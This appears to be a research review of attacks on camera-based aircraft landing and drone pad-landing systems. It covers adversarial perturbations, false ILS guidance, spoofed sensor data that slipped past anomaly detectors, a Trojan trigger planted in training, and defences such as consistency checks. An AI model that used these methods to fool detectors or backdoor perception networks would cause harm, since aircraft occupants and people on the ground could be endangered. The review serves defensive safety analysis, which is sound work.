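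In *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, Jia (2023) at the University of Illinois built a simulation in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's pose and the estimate drives navigation and control. Jia ran it end to end to find the conditions in which the aircraft can land safely. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 m down to the runway.

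The Illinois team's method defines a range of estimates that the vision system might give for each true position. The team calls this range a perception contract. It has to be wide enough to include nearly all the estimates seen in sampled images, but narrow enough that the aircraft stays safe whichever estimate in the range the controller receives. If the range is too wide to prove safety, the method divides the lighting conditions into smaller groups and repeats the process. It identified conditions in which the landing was safe and others, such as a low sun, that could make it unsafe.

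Neither Illinois project focused on adversarial images. Li, Yang and their co-authors varied the strength and direction of the light. Their proof holds only if the vision system's estimates stay inside the contract, which they check by random sampling. Their formula requires about 23,000 images for 99% confidence that the measured share of estimates inside the contract is at most one percentage point too high. A painted pattern that never appears in those images could push the estimates outside the contract on every approach. The contract would still be useful in an attack test, because it gives a position error that the landing can provably tolerate at each point.

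In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues tested a design that works with existing autopilots. It combines camera and inertial data in a Kalman filter and converts the result into the same deviation signals that an ILS receiver produces. They simulated many landings of a Boeing 747 at Toulouse in varied conditions. The image processing is conventional, so adversarial patches designed for neural networks may not affect it, but false markings could.

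Their system tracks the area around the runway from image to image. To stop this area from drifting, the system compares it with the position predicted by the filter and recentres it on the detected runway centreline. Both methods should help with ordinary tracking errors. But if the software kept detecting a false centreline, recentring would move the tracked area towards it. The filter's estimate would gradually shift too, because it uses the same camera, so the comparison might not correct the mistake.

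### Computed perturbations while taxiing

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) added computed perturbations to a closed-loop X-Plane simulation of a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing took one image a second. Software reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network turned these into a rudder command. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

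For each image, a verification tool calculated the small pixel changes that would push the rudder furthest left or right. A search algorithm then chose left or right at each step, looking for a sequence that would take the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. The table gives results for the simplest version of the search, with the largest allowed pixel change converted to brightness levels out of 255.

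| Largest change to a pixel | Aircraft left the taxiway? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 levels | No | – |
| 6.9 levels | No | – |
| 7.1 levels | Yes | 26 s |
| 8.9 levels | Yes | 21 s |
| 10.2 levels | Yes | 11 s |

As the attack makes the aircraft drift left, the network detects the growing offset and steers right. When the perturbation is small, this correction cancels the false command. With a perturbation of 5.1 levels, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline even though every image was attacked.

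Timing also mattered. At 8.9 levels, pushing left in every image did not take the aircraft off the taxiway. The successful sequence steered it right, then sharply left, so that it crossed the centreline at an angle and continued past the edge. Testing only for the largest error in each image would miss this sequence. These swings last several seconds, so a filter that smooths over one or two seconds would probably remove little of their effect.

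Random changes had much less effect. When Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random perturbations for each image and used the most effective one, the aircraft stayed within 5 m even at 8.9 levels. Random noise can still make steering less accurate. In *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 m off the centreline had to get within 1 m of it after taxiing no more than 100 m. With random noise in every image, it did not reach a 90% likelihood of doing so.

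The computed attack worked when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, but the same policy failed from starting points where the aircraft crossed on a dash. The perturbations also tended to darken the taxiway's edge lines, which suggests that worn or dirty markings could weaken the network similarly.

An attacker would need to intercept the image stream to carry out this attack, because the perturbation changes with every image. A pattern on the ground can't switch from pushing right to pushing left when the aircraft reaches a certain angle. The network was also tiny and ran without a filter or second sensor. The brightness thresholds therefore don't apply to landing systems, but the experiment shows that feedback can cancel an attack that changes the network's output for every image.

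*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) also altered taxiing images, to raise the calculated cost of steering back to the centreline. The result doesn't show whether an aircraft would leave the runway, because that cost isn't a distance from the centreline and the images came from a fixed dataset.

### A real marking that steered an aircraft off the runway

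A network can also steer an aircraft off a runway without any attack. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a similar taxiing system and calculated all the starting positions and headings from which it would leave the runway. From one group of starting points in morning light, the network mistook a genuine side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway.

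The researchers then covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft completed its run from the same starting point. It also completed the run at night, when the marking was too dark for the network to detect. When they brightened only the marking in a night image, the error in the estimated position grew. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the marking caused the failure.

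The side-marking failure is the closest closed-loop evidence on altered ground markings. A fixed marking that no one had designed to mislead the network caused the aircraft to leave the runway. In the TaxiNet study described earlier, a simulated tyre mark had a negligible effect. The two studies used different networks and marks, but the search method may also help explain the different results. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find one case of the side-marking failure, so a small random test could easily miss it.

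The threshold for failure also differs between studies. Chakraborty and Bansal count only runs that end at least 10 m from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, was to stay within 1.5 m of it. If a marking pulled the aircraft 5 m to one side, the run would violate Boeing's requirement but would not count as a failure for Chakraborty and Bansal.

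*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) aims to prove that a taxiing aircraft will stay on the runway. It replaces the camera with a second network that generates runway images, which makes the closed loop simple enough to analyse mathematically. Chakraborty and Bansal object that such results are only as accurate as the model that replaces the camera. The proof doesn't cover false markings if the image generator never learned to draw them.

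A taxiing aircraft moves slowly, can stop, and has a detailed view of nearby markings. On approach, it moves about 14 times faster and the markings cover only a few pixels. However, the whole runway outline is visible from the air, which may make it easier for the software to reject a single misleading line.

### False radio guidance

Tests of false ILS signals show what an autopilot does when its guidance is wrong. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) used the automatic landing feature in X-Plane. They shifted the sideways guidance by a fixed angle and ran five landings for each setting.

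| False sideways guidance | Average touchdown offset, one side | Average touchdown offset, other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 17.9 m | 17.3 m |
| 1.0° | 33.9 m | 35.2 m |
| 1.5° | 51.7 m | 52.1 m |

The autopilot followed the false guidance closely. Each extra half degree of false guidance moved the touchdown by about 17 m, as expected if the aircraft was flying straight towards a point about 2 km beyond touchdown, roughly where an ILS localizer antenna stands. On a 45 m runway, an offset of 18 m would put one set of wheels near or over the edge. The instruments showed no abrupt change when the attack began.

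With a false glide path of 2.9° instead of 3°, the aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. Geometry alone doesn't explain this, because a change of 0.1° hardly moves the point where the path meets the ground. The automatic landing feature's behaviour close to the ground probably contributed.

These results apply to false guidance in general, because an autopilot will follow a smooth, believable deviation signal whatever its source. Kraïem and colleagues' camera system sends an autopilot the same type of signal as ILS, so a steady false deviation from the camera should have a similar effect.

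The results can't show whether anyone could cause such a deviation through a camera. Sathaye and colleagues controlled the guidance signal directly and adjusted it continuously using the aircraft's GPS position. A painted pattern is fixed, and it would first have to mislead the network. The same angular error also has a different effect in a camera system. If the software measures direction to the near end of the runway, a constant error of 0.5° produces an offset of 16 m at 1 nautical mile but only 2.4 m at 280 m. An ILS error of 0.5° still produces an offset of 18 m at touchdown because the antenna is at the far end of the runway.

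### What a corner check can detect

The corner check introduced earlier can reject some bad positions before they reach the autopilot. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues adapted it from a satellite-receiver method called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). The software measures the gaps between the detected corners and where the calculated pose would put them, and scales each gap by the network's uncertainty:

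$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2}\right)$$

Here $r_{x,k}$ and $r_{y,k}$ are the horizontal and vertical gaps at corner $k$, and $\sigma_{x,k}$ and $\sigma_{y,k}$ are the network's predicted uncertainties. A large $s$ means that no aircraft position fits the four corners well. If these uncertainties are right, $s$ exceeds 13.8 in about one normal image in a thousand. A five-minute approach at six images a second would produce about two false alarms, so the software would need a higher cut-off or several alarms in a row before it stopped the guidance.

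The team tested the check on LARD images, where the network's average corner error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The team then recreated this error in all 1,261 validation images, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

The check depends on accurate uncertainties. The network was slightly overconfident, and the team suggests increasing its predicted uncertainties by about 20%. If the true errors were 20% larger than predicted, a cut-off of 13.8 would cause about eight false alarms per thousand images instead of one. An attack could also hide a mismatch by making the network output large uncertainties, which would shrink $s$. To guard against this, the system could also stop the guidance whenever the uncertainties become too large.

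Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more alike, so it can miss a false runway outline with the right proportions. A consistency check detects disagreement between measurements but can't by itself show that they are correct.

Discarding doubtful corners can also weaken the check. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* includes a version of its model that removes uncertain keypoints. If a system relies on four corners and drops one, the remaining three supply six coordinates for the six unknowns in the pose, so a pose can usually fit them exactly even if one corner is wrong. A system that uses more points on the runway can drop a few and still have enough left for the check.

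### Checks over time and between sensors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that flag boxes with an unlikely position or shape and objects that appear and disappear between images. These monitors should catch an attack that works only in some images, but they could miss a steady shift in the detected runway position.

Inertial sensors have a similar limitation. If the position estimated from the camera suddenly jumps 15 m sideways, the inertial sensors will show that the aircraft didn't move that way. But if the error is present from the first detection or grows slowly, there is no jump to check against the inertial data. Once the aircraft has settled on the false centreline, its heading and sideways speed look normal.

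A sensor that measures position independently is more useful, but only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the camera's sideways position has a stated uncertainty of 3 m and GPS has 6 m. The normal difference between them then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.7\ \text{m}.$$

If the software rejects differences between the camera and GPS positions larger than three standard deviations, or 20 m, it will accept a camera error of 15 m. A standard filter gives the camera 80% of the weight because it appears more precise, so the combined position is 12 m off. With a GPS uncertainty of 2 m, the cut-off falls to 11 m and the software detects the disagreement. It still needs a third source, or a rule about which sensor to trust, to decide which one is wrong.

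Height is often easier to check. When Shoouri and colleagues replaced the camera's height estimate with a reading from a simulated barometer, the average height error fell from 0.69 m to 0.03 m. A real barometric altimeter is less precise and needs the correct pressure setting. But paint on the runway can't affect it, so it could limit the vertical error from a visual attack.

Another option is to train a monitor on failures of the whole system. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) calculates the positions from which a taxiing aircraft would leave the runway, using three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions, then trains a neural network as a monitor to recognize camera images from those positions. The monitor learned that some views are dangerous in one light and safe in another, for example when runway lights help the controller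 at night. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) adds a fallback controller to reduce failures during operation. The monitor learned from ordinary scenes, so it might not recognize an unfamiliar painted pattern as a danger.

### When a go-around helps

A warning protects the aircraft only if the crew has time to act on it. In the constant-error example, the aircraft is 5.4 m off the centreline after 6 seconds, the Category I time to alert. If the crew abandons the approach then, at a height of about 75 m, the attack delays the flight but probably does not endanger it. If the error began 20 m above the ground, a warning 6 seconds later would come after touchdown.

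If there is no warning, the pilot's view of the runway is the next safeguard. The example aircraft reaches 60 m, the usual Category I decision height, about 10 seconds after the error begins. It is then 8.5 m left of the centreline but still lined up with the left half of the runway. A pilot might notice the offset and correct it, or might accept it as normal and continue. Sathaye and colleagues consider false guidance most dangerous in Category III landings, where the decision height can be as low as 15 m and a go-around may come too late.

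On an aircraft without a pilot, software has to decide whether to go around, and if it loses the runway detection, it has to climb away without the camera. If the detection is shifted but steady, the software has no reason to go around unless another sensor gives a conflicting reading. A second approach to the same runway would encounter the same pattern, so after a go-around the software would also need to switch to other guidance or divert to another runway.

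## Attacks on drones that land on pads and markers

Commercial delivery drones such as Amazon's and Zipline's fly to a marked site by GPS and use vision for the final descent (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments*). Researchers have run closed-loop attacks on camera-guided drones, but apparently not on runway landings. Only some of the results apply to aircraft on a 3° path, because a drone looks almost straight down at a small target from a short distance.

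### Landing on a coded marker

A coded marker is a black square on a white background, with a grid of black and white cells inside. ArUco and AprilTag are two common families. According to *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025), ArUco software finds a marker by separating high-contrast regions from the background, keeping the square ones, correcting the perspective, reading the cells as a code and looking the code up in a list of permitted markers. None of these steps needs a neural network, so there is no network for an adversarial pattern to mislead.

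A 6 × 6 grid allows 2³⁶ codes, or about 69 billion. Li (2025) explains in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* that systems use only a small share of these codes, chosen so that any two differ in many cells. Dirt or glare on a few cells is then unlikely to turn one marker into another. Choosing codes this way doesn't protect against an exact copy of a marker, because the copy has the right code.

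The marker's known width gives its distance through the same formula as the runway's width, $Z = fW/w$. If the marker's centre is $u$ pixels from the centre of the image, the drone's sideways offset is

$$X = \frac{Z\,u}{f}.$$

The drone's position and orientation relative to the marker can also be calculated from the marker's four corners, using a perspective-n-point (PnP) method. But from directly above, a small square tilted slightly one way looks almost the same as one tilted the other way, so the calculated orientation can be wrong. Springer, Guðmundsson and Kyas (2024) avoid this problem by steering mainly by the direction from the drone to the pad. *quARtet Marker* (2026) instead combines the corners of several markers in one PnP calculation, which can still work if one marker is covered.

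### Landing on a learned pad detector

Many pads have no coded marker, so some systems use a network trained to recognize the pad itself. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, trained a YOLOv8 detector on Google Earth images of helipads. The detector draws a box around the pad, and a Kalman filter tracks the box from image to image. The controller moves the aircraft sideways until the box is centered in the image, and lowers the aircraft until the box reaches the expected size. An error in the box's position therefore moves the aircraft sideways, and an error in its size changes the aircraft's height.

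Rasul and Yoon tested a vision-based landing system in a simulator with a NASA air-taxi model, starting at heights of up to 120 m. After tuning the training images, they estimated the chance of a successful landing at 87% in clear daylight and 82% on a clear night. They tested no attacks, so these figures are a baseline for how often such a system fails without one.

### Centimetres or metres

A drone's camera captures its landing target in much more detail than the camera in the earlier runway example, where a 10 m square on the ground was about 11 pixels wide and 0.6 pixels tall. If a drone is 5 m above a marker 0.75 m wide and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the marker spans 150 pixels in both directions. A one-pixel shift then moves the calculated position by 5 mm, and a one-pixel width error changes the calculated height by 3.3 cm.

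Some drone landings also need much greater accuracy. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for charging and docking stations at under 10 cm. Kang and Shin's *Precise Drone Landing System Using Aruco Maker* reports a measured landing error of under about 5 cm with an ArUco marker, so a working system can meet that requirement. A predicted box shifted by a third of the marker's width would be 25 cm off, but mAP@50 would still count it as correct.

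Simulation studies often use looser limits. Yao and colleagues accept an estimated marker position within 2 m of the true one, and Rasul and Yoon accept a landing within 4 m of the pad's centre. Liang and colleagues count a landing as a failure only if it is more than 1.5 m from the centre of a 1.5 m marker. Their simulated drone is 1 m wide, so it could land 1.3 m directly to one side of the centre, entirely off the marker, and still pass.

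### False images of a moving pad

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a quadcopter landing on a moving vehicle that carried an ArUco marker. They assumed an attacker who can read and replace the drone's camera images and its GPS and inertial data, which someone who can only paint or print a pattern cannot do.

The false images showed the marker where it would appear if the drone were slightly off its true position. This displacement grew smoothly, at a rate consistent with how the drone flies, and the false GPS and inertial data matched it. As the controller corrected the false displacement, it steered the drone away from the vehicle.

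Two anomaly detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, monitored the data. One raised an alarm when measurements differed too much from a Kalman filter's prediction, and the other was a neural network. Over ten runs, the alarm rate during the attack stayed close to 1%, so neither detector distinguished the attack from normal flight. The drone was 1 m from the marker when the vehicle left the camera's view. In a separate task where the drone only had to follow the vehicle, the error reached 3 m. Khazraei and colleagues did not test a real drone.

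The attack stayed hidden only if it began with a very small error. With a larger starting error, detection in the landing task rose to 55% for the Kalman-based detector and 79% for the network. A smaller starting error takes longer to move the drone, so a quick landing gives the attacker less time.

Both detectors did much better when Khazraei and colleagues changed the images but left the other sensors alone. With the drone 0.4 m off course, the Kalman-based detector caught 79% of cases in one task and 65% in the other, and the network caught 42% and 64%. In the first task, both detectors caught every case once the drone was at least 0.6 m off course. The paper's text and table captions differ on which figures are for landing and which are for following.

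A real drone might not detect such small errors, because GPS can be off by up to several metres, according to *Precision Landing*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4. Inertial sensors would help little against a slow drift, as on a runway approach.

### A trigger planted during training

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of attack in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*. In a Trojan attack, the attacker tampers with a network's training so that it gives wrong answers when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. The network works normally on other images, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the tampering.

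The team filmed landing pads from a drone and extracted more than 5,000 images. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels, to teach the network to misclassify images with the pattern. The paper's abstract names DroNet, a drone navigation network, but the method section describes a network of about 15 million parameters based on VGG16, a standard image classifier. Its accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 73.3% on images with the pattern.

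The network still classified almost three quarters of the triggered images correctly. Ahmari and colleagues don't report how a normally trained network would do on the same images, so some of the drop could come from the pattern covering part of the pad, although a small pattern probably wouldn't account for all of it. The test used still images and measured classification, so it doesn't show how far a drone would land from the pad.

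An adversarial patch exploits what the network has already learned, so retraining the network may stop the patch from working. To plant a Trojan, the attacker needs access to the training images or to the network itself, but can then choose almost any pattern as the trigger. Anyone who downloads the finished network and builds on it may also inherit the Trojan.

Trojan attacks could matter for runways because the trigger can be a plain shape that remains visible from a shallow angle. Researchers commonly build on public networks and datasets, as Ahmari and colleagues did with VGG16. But Daedalean collects and labels its own images, so an attacker would probably need help from someone at the company or one of its suppliers. Nobody appears to have tested a Trojan in a runway detector.

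### Patterns that help a network

The sensitivity that makes adversarial patches possible can also be useful. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed patterns that make objects easier for a network to recognize. The method reverses the calculation behind an adversarial attack and looks for the pattern that makes the network's error as small as possible:

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(D(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

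For the landing experiment, the team trained a network on simulated images to estimate a drone's position relative to a pad. They computed a surface pattern for the pad that reduced the network's error, and compared it with a standard pad in simulated dust and fog. With the designed pattern, the drone landed faster and was more likely to land correctly. The paper gives the size of the improvement only in a chart.

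Salman and colleagues also tested printed patterns on four household objects. They photographed each object from 18 positions, with and without its pattern. A network recognized a toy racing car in 22% of the photographs without the pattern and 83% with it. Across all four objects, the network was correct on 27 of 72 photographs without the patterns and 48 of 72 with them. So a computed pattern can still help recognition after printing, though these were close-up photographs of small objects.

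The same method could make landing pads more reliable in bad weather. But if a pattern makes a network very confident that it has found the pad, an attacker might be able to place a copy elsewhere as a decoy. Salman and colleagues didn't test copies, or whether an adversarial patch could overcome a designed pattern. A runway pattern would also have to work from a shallow angle and fit the standard markings pilots rely on.

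### Covered, competing and copied markers

Apparently no one has published a flight test of a copied landing marker or of an adversarial patch placed beside a pad. The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who searched for failures in three systems that land drones on markers. They varied the weather, lighting and marker position, and moved people, dogs and birds around the landing site.

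In one simulation, the drone landed on marker 3 instead of its target, marker 0. Software that reads a marker's code correctly should reject the wrong number, but two of the three systems used a neural network to find markers. In other simulations, a partly covered marker in fog and a marker beside a black object went undetected.

The team reproduced some of these failures with a real drone flying 5 m above a lawn, using a marker 0.75 m wide. The drone lost the marker when a branch covered part of it, and it detected a person in a black hoodie as a marker. These flights show that ordinary objects not designed to mislead the network can cause lost and false detections, but they do not show how often this would happen.

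In Liang and colleagues' tests on a simulated court with painted lines and tree roots, the system using conventional marker detection failed in 71.5% of scenarios, mostly because of detection errors. A similar system with a neural network failed in 31.0%. These results don't support Li's argument that coded markers are so distinctive that software normally doesn't miss them or detect them where there are none. The failure rates are high partly because the scenarios came from a search for failures. For the most advanced system, this search produced failures in 20.6% of scenarios on the same court, compared with 9.4% for random tests.

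False detections also occur when nobody is trying to cause them. In Yao and colleagues' 966 simulated searches, the drone detected a marker more than 2 m from the real one in 2.4% to 6.8% of cases, depending on the search method. Most of the flights with these errors started at about the same height as the successful ones, so distance alone doesn't explain the errors.

To defend against copied markers, Li proposes displaying the marker on a screen and changing it when a copy appears. In the example, a bus carries the marker on its roof and sends roadside cameras the code it will show. If an attacker copies each new code, the code change and the cameras' picture can be timed for the same prearranged moment. A landing pad could do the same, but the drone would then depend on a secure radio link. Li has not tested the idea.

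### Patches that steer drones in flight

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* describes patches that make a neural network report a pose chosen by the attacker. In real flights, the patches steered a drone that was using the network to follow a person. UC Irvine describes another attack, in which a patterned umbrella makes a tracking drone calculate that a stationary person is moving away, so the drone flies closer to keep its set distance.

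These flights matter for runway systems because the attackers controlled the direction of the error. The patches shifted the drones' estimates, and the drones acted on them, whereas the printed-patch tests on cars mainly measured missed detections. The landing systems most similar to these drones calculate position directly from the image, without finding corners first.

However, a person-following drone flies near its target, and the attacker can move the patch as the drone reacts, which isn't possible with a painted pattern. The drone also doesn't know the person's position in advance, while a runway has fixed coordinates that software can compare with GPS.

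### When the drone gives up

Autopilots have rules for what to do when they lose sight of the landing target. By default, PX4 treats a target as lost after 5 seconds without seeing it. Depending on the settings, the drone then either makes a normal landing where it is or climbs and searches again, landing where it is if the searches fail. Within 10 cm of the ground, it keeps descending even if it can't see the target.

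ArduPilot's *Precision Landing and Loiter* describes similar rules for another open-source autopilot. The operator can set the drone to land normally right away, retry a set number of times and then land, or retry and then hover. Hovering is safer for a drone returning to a boat, where a normal landing could end in the water.

Failing to detect a marker can be dangerous. Without the marker, a GPS error of several metres could put a drone over the edge of a roof, and repeated searches use up the battery. Liang and colleagues cite a delivery drone that can hover for only two minutes. An attacker who keeps covering the marker could force the drone to land somewhere else.

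These rules apply when the target is missing, but not when it is in the wrong place. PX4 starts the descent when the drone is within 20 cm of the detected target, so a drone directly above a decoy would meet this condition. The next table compares several errors with three landing limits. The decoy's distance is only an example.

| Error | Docking station (10 cm) | Liang and colleagues' limit (1.5 m) | Rasul and Yoon's limit (4 m) |
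|---|---|---|---|
| Box shifted by a third of a 0.75 m marker: 0.25 m | Too large | Within limit | Within limit |
| Khazraei and colleagues, landing: 1 m | Too large | Within limit | Within limit |
| Khazraei and colleagues, following: 3 m | Too large | Too large | Within limit |
| Decoy marker 5 m away | Too large | Too large | Too large |

The 1 m landing error is ten times the docking limit but passes both looser tests. A study that reports only whether a landing succeeded could therefore miss an attack that would prevent docking.

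PX4 can also use a stationary marker to improve the drone's velocity and position estimates. But if a false marker appears to move, that apparent motion can corrupt the estimates the software would need to detect the error. A monitor should therefore keep at least one position estimate that doesn't use the marker.

### Vertiports

Vertiports are landing sites for air taxis, which carry passengers and are larger than delivery drones. Recent security research on vertiports has concentrated on threats other than patches and altered markings. For example, *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies aircraft that report false arrival times to land earlier or cause congestion. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial patches, glare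 and optical deception among the threats to air-taxi cameras, but there appears to be no published test of such an attack on a vertiport landing.

One defence Ghazanfari and colleagues list is to check that the camera and lidar data show the same scene geometry. This could expose a picture of a pad on a sloping or uneven surface, but a decoy on flat ground might pass. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) covers another check, for object labels that don't make sense in the scene and could lead a drone to the wrong landing zone. It also warns that training networks on attacked images takes too much computing power for many small drones.

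Rasul and Yoon's simulator would be a good place to start testing because it already uses a learned pad detector to land a simulated air taxi. Researchers could add a second pad or a pattern beside the real pad and measure where the aircraft lands.

### From pads to runways

An attack with a computed patch is more plausible on a pad than beside a runway because the drone sees the patch from almost directly above. In the 5 m example, a patch as large as the marker would span 150 pixels in each direction, about four times as many as Shrestha and colleagues' vehicle patch at its design height. A successful attack on a pad would therefore be weak evidence that a patch would work against an aircraft on a 3° path.

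The shallow view also rules out a defence available to drones, which is identifying the landing site by a coded marker. A marker with a 6 × 6 code and a black border is eight cells across. If each cell had to cover 3 × 3 pixels in the aircraft camera described earlier, the marker would have to be about 22 m wide and over 400 m long to be readable from 1 nautical mile. Runway systems will probably have to keep identifying the runway from GPS and a database.

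The findings on Trojans and on comparing the camera with other sensors depend much less on the viewpoint. A Trojan is in the network before the flight, so it could affect a runway detector if the trigger is visible from the approach path. Comparing sensors should also work for runways, and may be more useful there, because GPS with an error of 2 m can't confirm that a drone is within 10 cm of a docking station but can reveal a camera error approaching the 40 m horizontal alert limit.
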